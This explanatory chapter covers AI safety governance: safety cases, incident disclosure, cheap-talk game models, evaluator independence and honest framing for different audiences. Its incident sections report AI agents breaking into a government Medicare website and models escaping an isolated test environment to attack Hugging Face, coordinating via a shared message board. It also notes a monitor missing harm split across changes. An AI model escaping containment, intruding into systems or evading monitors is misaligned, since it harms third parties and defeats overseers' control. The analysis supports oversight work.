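Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks the safety case format contributes to such failures. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that requiring people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. She would rather they start with the ways the system could cause harm and try to show that it is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar objection to safety cases for AI, but Leveson could draw on decades of accidents.

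Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was simply a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, written by people who knew the aircraft, and focused on its main risks. He did not recommend going back to checklists. Defenders can also point out that a company can follow prescriptive rules as thoughtlessly as it can write a safety case.

Neither side can prove its point with accident figures, because industries that use safety cases differ from those that don't in many other ways. The Nimrod crash does show that the method can fail even though its inventors had good intentions.

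An official can look for signs of paper compliance without redoing the analysis. She could ask Larch for its list of unresolved hazards and the date it closed each of the others. She could ask the independent reviewer to explain one of the twelve misses without notes. She could also ask what Larch changed because of something it found while writing the safety case. If it changed nothing, either the design was already remarkably safe or Larch didn't look very hard for problems. The offshore operator that discovered its missing shutdown valves, by contrast, could have pointed to a £6 million bill.

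### The Medicare breach

Even a sound technical account can fail if it arrives too late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed:

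- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into the website and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally, after reviewing past tests and training runs.
- On 10 September, at 2.42 in the morning, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, nearly 36 hours later, staff found the email during a daily check.
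- On 15 September, they confirmed that the website had a weakness.

According to the email, the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords. All of this may well be true, and if so, the direct harm was limited.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had to explain the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. It had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The prime minister had already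 said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon's reason had some merit, since a company that reports too early may name the wrong cause or alarm people about nothing. But for 83 days after the breach, the Australian government could not look for damage, save its own records or repair the website. When it did hear, it had to rely heavily on OpenAI's account of what OpenAI's agent had done. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but it also reminded the committee that it was hearing only about incidents OpenAI had found and chosen to report.

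The European Code offers a way around Kwon's problem. A company's first report of a serious incident covers what it knows of the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response, and can mark what it doesn't know. The root cause analysis can follow up to 60 days after the company has resolved the incident. The Code also doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. If that rule had applied in Australia and the breach had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it sent the email.

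California's law would probably not have helped. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death or injury, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign statistics website and hurts nobody doesn't clearly fit any of these, so OpenAI could have complied fully with the law and still had to apologise in Sydney.

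The government was not quick either. After OpenAI's email, news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Giving notice therefore includes sending the warning to the right person, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would use all the right channels in future.

In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The review itself created no new duty (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). But the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare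 breach*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting.

Larch could prepare for such a rule before it admits its first customer. The head of safety could draft a one-page notice with blanks for the date, the customer and the suspected harm. They could also list whom to call in each country and name an employee who may send the notice without waiting for the chief executive's approval.

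## What happens when several audiences are listening

Larch's chief executive will meet investors on Monday and regulators on Tuesday. He would like the agent to sound powerful to investors, because powerful agents sell, but modest to regulators, because they worry less about an agent that can't do much. He could do this without telling an outright lie by showing investors the hardest tasks the agent has completed and regulators the tasks it failed.

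### Why people may believe a public statement more readily

Farrell and Gibbons (1989) built an economic model of this temptation in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. A speaker knows a fact that two listeners don't. The speaker makes a claim about it, and each listener then acts on what she believes. The claim is "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker gives up nothing to make it and the listeners can't check it.

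Suppose the fact is whether Larch's agent is powerful or modest. The table uses invented figures to show how much better off Larch is when an audience believes the truth than when it believes the opposite.

| | Investors | Regulators | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is powerful | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| The agent is modest | −2 | +4 | +2 |

In a private meeting with investors, Larch would call its agent powerful even if it were modest, because telling the truth would leave Larch 2 worse off. Investors who understand this learn nothing from the claim and should ignore it. Regulators can't rely on what Larch tells them in private either, because it would call the agent modest whether or not it is.

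In public, Larch has to tell investors and regulators the same thing. If the agent is powerful, telling the truth instead of lying gains Larch 3 with investors and loses it 1 with regulators, a net gain of 2. If the agent is modest, telling the truth loses Larch 2 with investors and gains it 4 with regulators, again a net gain of 2. Larch does better by telling the truth in either case, so both audiences can believe its public statement even though neither could believe a private one. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

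A speaker will be honest with one audience only if neither number in that audience's column is negative, and honest in public only if the same is true of the last column. A speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would therefore also be honest in public, but the reverse isn't always true.

Suppose the −1 becomes −5, perhaps because officials have begun to ban powerful agents for a year at a time. Telling the truth publicly about a powerful agent is now worth 3 − 5, or −2, so Larch would call it modest. Larch would say the same of an agent that really was modest, so nobody could believe the claim. A company with a harmless product therefore could not prove this by talking.

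A second audience can also prevent honesty that would have been possible in private. If investors punished exaggeration, so that the −2 in their column became +2, Larch would tell them the truth in private, but the −5 would still stop it from doing so in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the subject will read them. Similarly, Larch might be frank with a regulator about a weakness only when investors aren't listening. This is an argument for some confidential reporting.

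Larch may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without any statement, investors assume the agent is powerful and regulators assume it is modest. With the original figures, silence is worth 3 to Larch if the agent is powerful and 4 if it is modest, while telling the truth is worth 2 in either case. So a law that forces Larch to publish something can produce believable information that the company would not have volunteered.

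The model leaves out reputation and penalties for lying, so it fits a conference speech better than a prospectus. It also assumes that each audience cares only about the fact and its own choice, but Larch's investors care a great deal about what regulators do, and may not welcome news that the agent is powerful if a ban would follow. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that when the speaker can be one of three types instead of two, private talk is sometimes informative where no public statement would be credible. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found some support for the basic idea when people played such games in a laboratory. More information got through in the games where the theory allows honesty, and adding a second audience clearly changed communication with the first.

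### What an audience does to the speaker's judgement

In the model, the speaker knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Real speakers are often unsure, and the prospect of facing an audience can change what they believe as well as what they say. National Academies work on analysts distinguishes between these two effects. Larch's head of safety might word her memo to please the chief executive and still know about the problem, but if she has talked herself out of believing in it, nobody is left to raise it.

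In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify oneself to others. They found support for three patterns that the experiment in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) had tested. People who know their audience's views tend to drift towards them, because this is the easiest way to gain acceptance. People who don't know those views, and haven't committed themselves, think more flexibly and anticipate objections. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

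According to Tetlock, the self-criticism appears when people learn, before they see the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves. He told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, don't know its views, and are under no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

Safety decisions rarely meet these conditions. Everyone at Larch knows that the chief executive wants to launch, and by the time the head of safety writes her memo, she has probably told several people what she thinks. Managers may also be more inclined to please than the people in laboratory studies. *Do the Right Thing* put staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what their main constituencies would accept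 rather than the most accurate information.

Larch could at least tell its testers, before the trials begin, that an experienced engineer from outside the project will question them about the results. It could wait to choose the engineer until the testers have finished writing. It might also help to have the head of safety write a single memo for investors and regulators, since she can't shift towards both audiences' views at once. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI developers.

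### Anthropic on pausing

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic made statements to staff, the public, governments and investors about whether it would stop developing AI if the danger became too great. Some of these statements contradict each other, while others differ because of changes in circumstances or emphasis.

In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back a model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

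This reversed the earlier promise to pause. The change may have been wise, since competitors had caught up and no government had imposed a similar rule on them. But such a promise is most useful when competitors are pressing ahead, so anyone who had relied on it lost its protection when they most needed it.

Anthropic made that change openly, but a smaller one was harder to notice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes how the company promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without defining the fourth in the promised detail. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The main version history did not flag the dropped promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed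 it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July. He added that slowing down did not mean halting training. He also thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weak models of the time. This is compatible with Anthropic's 2023 policy, which promised a pause only if later models became dangerous.

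The essay is also compatible with the February revision, even though the two sound very different. Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other steps depended on rival companies and governments. A company can want the whole industry to slow down while refusing to do so alone, just as someone can sincerely want higher taxes for everyone without sending the government extra money.

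Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said its call for a slower pace applied not to existing models but to ones that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon. The essay's concern about AI speeding up its own development supports this reading. But the sentence about slowing down did not include that limit, so a reader who remembered only that sentence had good reason to be surprised by the release.

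Anthropic gave investors a different emphasis, describing a steady stream of overlapping launches in a draft of its prospectus as a natural part of staying at the frontier and telling them that new models drive its revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, read the version Anthropic made public in October and concluded that the company would accept the evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Lawyers might defend this by arguing that a prospectus should not promise sacrifices that depend on other companies' decisions.

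Other critics doubted the essay itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some read it as a marketing ploy before the share sale and others as a plan that went nowhere near far enough. Dagens PS reports that AI companies' shares fell sharply afterwards, which would make the essay an odd choice of marketing. However, Anthropic's own shares were not yet trading, and a warning that a product is dangerously capable also advertises its capability.

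In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This doesn't contradict the September essay, because slowing is different from stopping. Audiences can rely on the conditional promise only if they know what evidence would change the company's mind. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe that competent work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

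A researcher could measure this effect by asking one person who had read only the prospectus, and another who had read only the September essay, how likely Anthropic is to delay its next model by three months while its rivals carry on. The second person would probably give a higher figure, though neither document contains a false statement about such a delay. Critics could at least compare the two documents, which they can't do with what a company says in private meetings.

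### Two reports on one incident

Comparing a company's statements can show whether they are consistent, but not whether they are true. Most audiences need someone else to check that. A fund manager who can't assess a safety argument herself can still reasonably rely on a competent person who examined it and was free to publish what they found.

The Hugging Face incident shows how difficult such an examination can be. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August OpenAI published its own account, and two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research published another, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). The outside report gives far more detail about how the agents behaved. Jackson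 and Ford (2026) recount in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and around 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. In the headings of its report, the company said that it ran such tests in a secure environment, although the models had got out of it, and that the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The claim about safeguards would matter to customers, and an independent investigator would want to test it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

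As well as defending itself, OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and that early signals could have prompted a faster response (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). This admission deserves more weight than a reassurance would because it goes against the company's interest.

The outsiders worked under conditions that OpenAI set. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a visit planned for two days that grew to six, over three trips. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack. Redwood Research's published copy of *Brief independent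 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer scope of about two and a half weeks, from 26 June to 13 July, which still leaves out the events of May.

Because they had so little time, the investigators used AI to help them read the transcripts. METR's chief scientist said that these models, which resembled the ones under investigation, were very credulous and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. Both published accounts also drew on OpenAI's records, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

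The investigators had two audiences, the public and the company that had given them access. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that their drafting and redactions reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate after serious incidents. Given this unusually candid disclosure, readers can probably trust the report's facts more than its tone.

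According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a fuller inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned repairs would remove the cause. Because this could take weeks or months, METR suggests narrower early investigations to give the public the basic facts sooner.

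### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators" would put outsiders inside a company before anything goes wrong. They would have roughly the same access as employees, check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

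The first disputes were about publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. If they were right, Anthropic was privately seeking control it had publicly rejected. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and redacted only confidential information.

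On 15 October Anthropic announced terms that were closer to the essay. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those at the lowest of three levels need Anthropic's approval to publish.

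Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes one security specialist who would rather have the arrangement than not, but regards six evaluators as a pilot. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. Six people can read only a small part of what a company of more than 5,000 produces. Another specialist called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

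Anthropic compares its scheme with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation organisation, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside.

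Even honest evaluations can mislead the public if the company chooses which ones to publish. Suppose Larch's agent is dangerous and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing this. If Larch commissions one report and has to publish it, the public gets false reassurance 20% of the time. If Larch can commission all three and publish only the most favourable, the figure rises to 49% (1 − 0.8³) without anyone falsifying anything, assuming the evaluators err independently. Larch could remove the problem by naming each evaluator before the work starts and promising to publish every report.

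The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of evaluator. If Larch asked an outsider to confirm that the monitor caught 188 of 200 changes, the outsider could do so after a day with the records. An investor who read "independently verified" might think she had also asked how often the agent would attempt harm unprompted. An evaluator should be able to add her own questions, interview staff privately, and list what she asked to see and didn't get. METR proposed private interviews and openness about limits on access the day before Anthropic's announcement. An investor or a minister can check for these conditions without understanding the transcripts.

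### A test for honest adaptation

Larch still has to write different versions for different people, and the philosopher Paul Grice offers a way to tell which differences are honest. In lectures in 1967, he described four maxims that people expect each other to follow in conversation. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. The maxim of quality is to avoid saying what one believes to be false or has too little evidence for. The maxim of relation is to be relevant, and the maxim of manner is to be clear.

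Because listeners expect this, they infer things that the speaker never says. Suppose the agent has a serious known weakness, and Larch truthfully tells a director that it has passed every required test. The director will assume that somebody would have mentioned a serious weakness, and wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

Larch can adapt quantity, relation and manner to each audience. An engineer needs the transcripts, while an investor needs to know what a failure would cost and may need the word "transcript" explained. The wording and detail may therefore differ between versions, but under quality the claim, the known doubts and the degree of confidence must stay the same, because the evidence doesn't change with the listener.

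| | To an engineer | To an investor | A version that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The monitor caught 188 of the 200 harmful changes that testers ordered | In tests, our monitor caught about 94% of planted harmful changes | Our monitor stops harmful changes |
| Known doubt | It scores each change separately, and all twelve misses were split across several | It has missed harm spread over several changes, which could lead to claims against us | None given |
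| Confidence | We can't infer the catch rate for unprompted changes from these trials | We don't know whether it will do as well in customers' real work | We are confident in our safeguards |

Larch can disclose the weakness without publishing the agent's exact method, as long as it says that it has left something out. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions serves the same purpose.

Grice explained how people who cooperate understand each other, but a company that wants permission to launch, such as Larch, is only partly cooperating with the official who can refuse it. She shouldn't treat Larch's silence as proof that there is no problem. She should ask directly what Larch knows that might change her mind, so that it would have to lie to mislead her.

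Larch could apply the test by giving every version to a colleague who has never worked on the agent. For each one, she would write down what Larch claims, what might be wrong with that claim, and what percentage of harmful changes she expects the monitor to miss. If her estimate is 6% after reading the engineers' version and 1% after reading the investors', Larch should rewrite the investors' version, even if every sentence in it is true.
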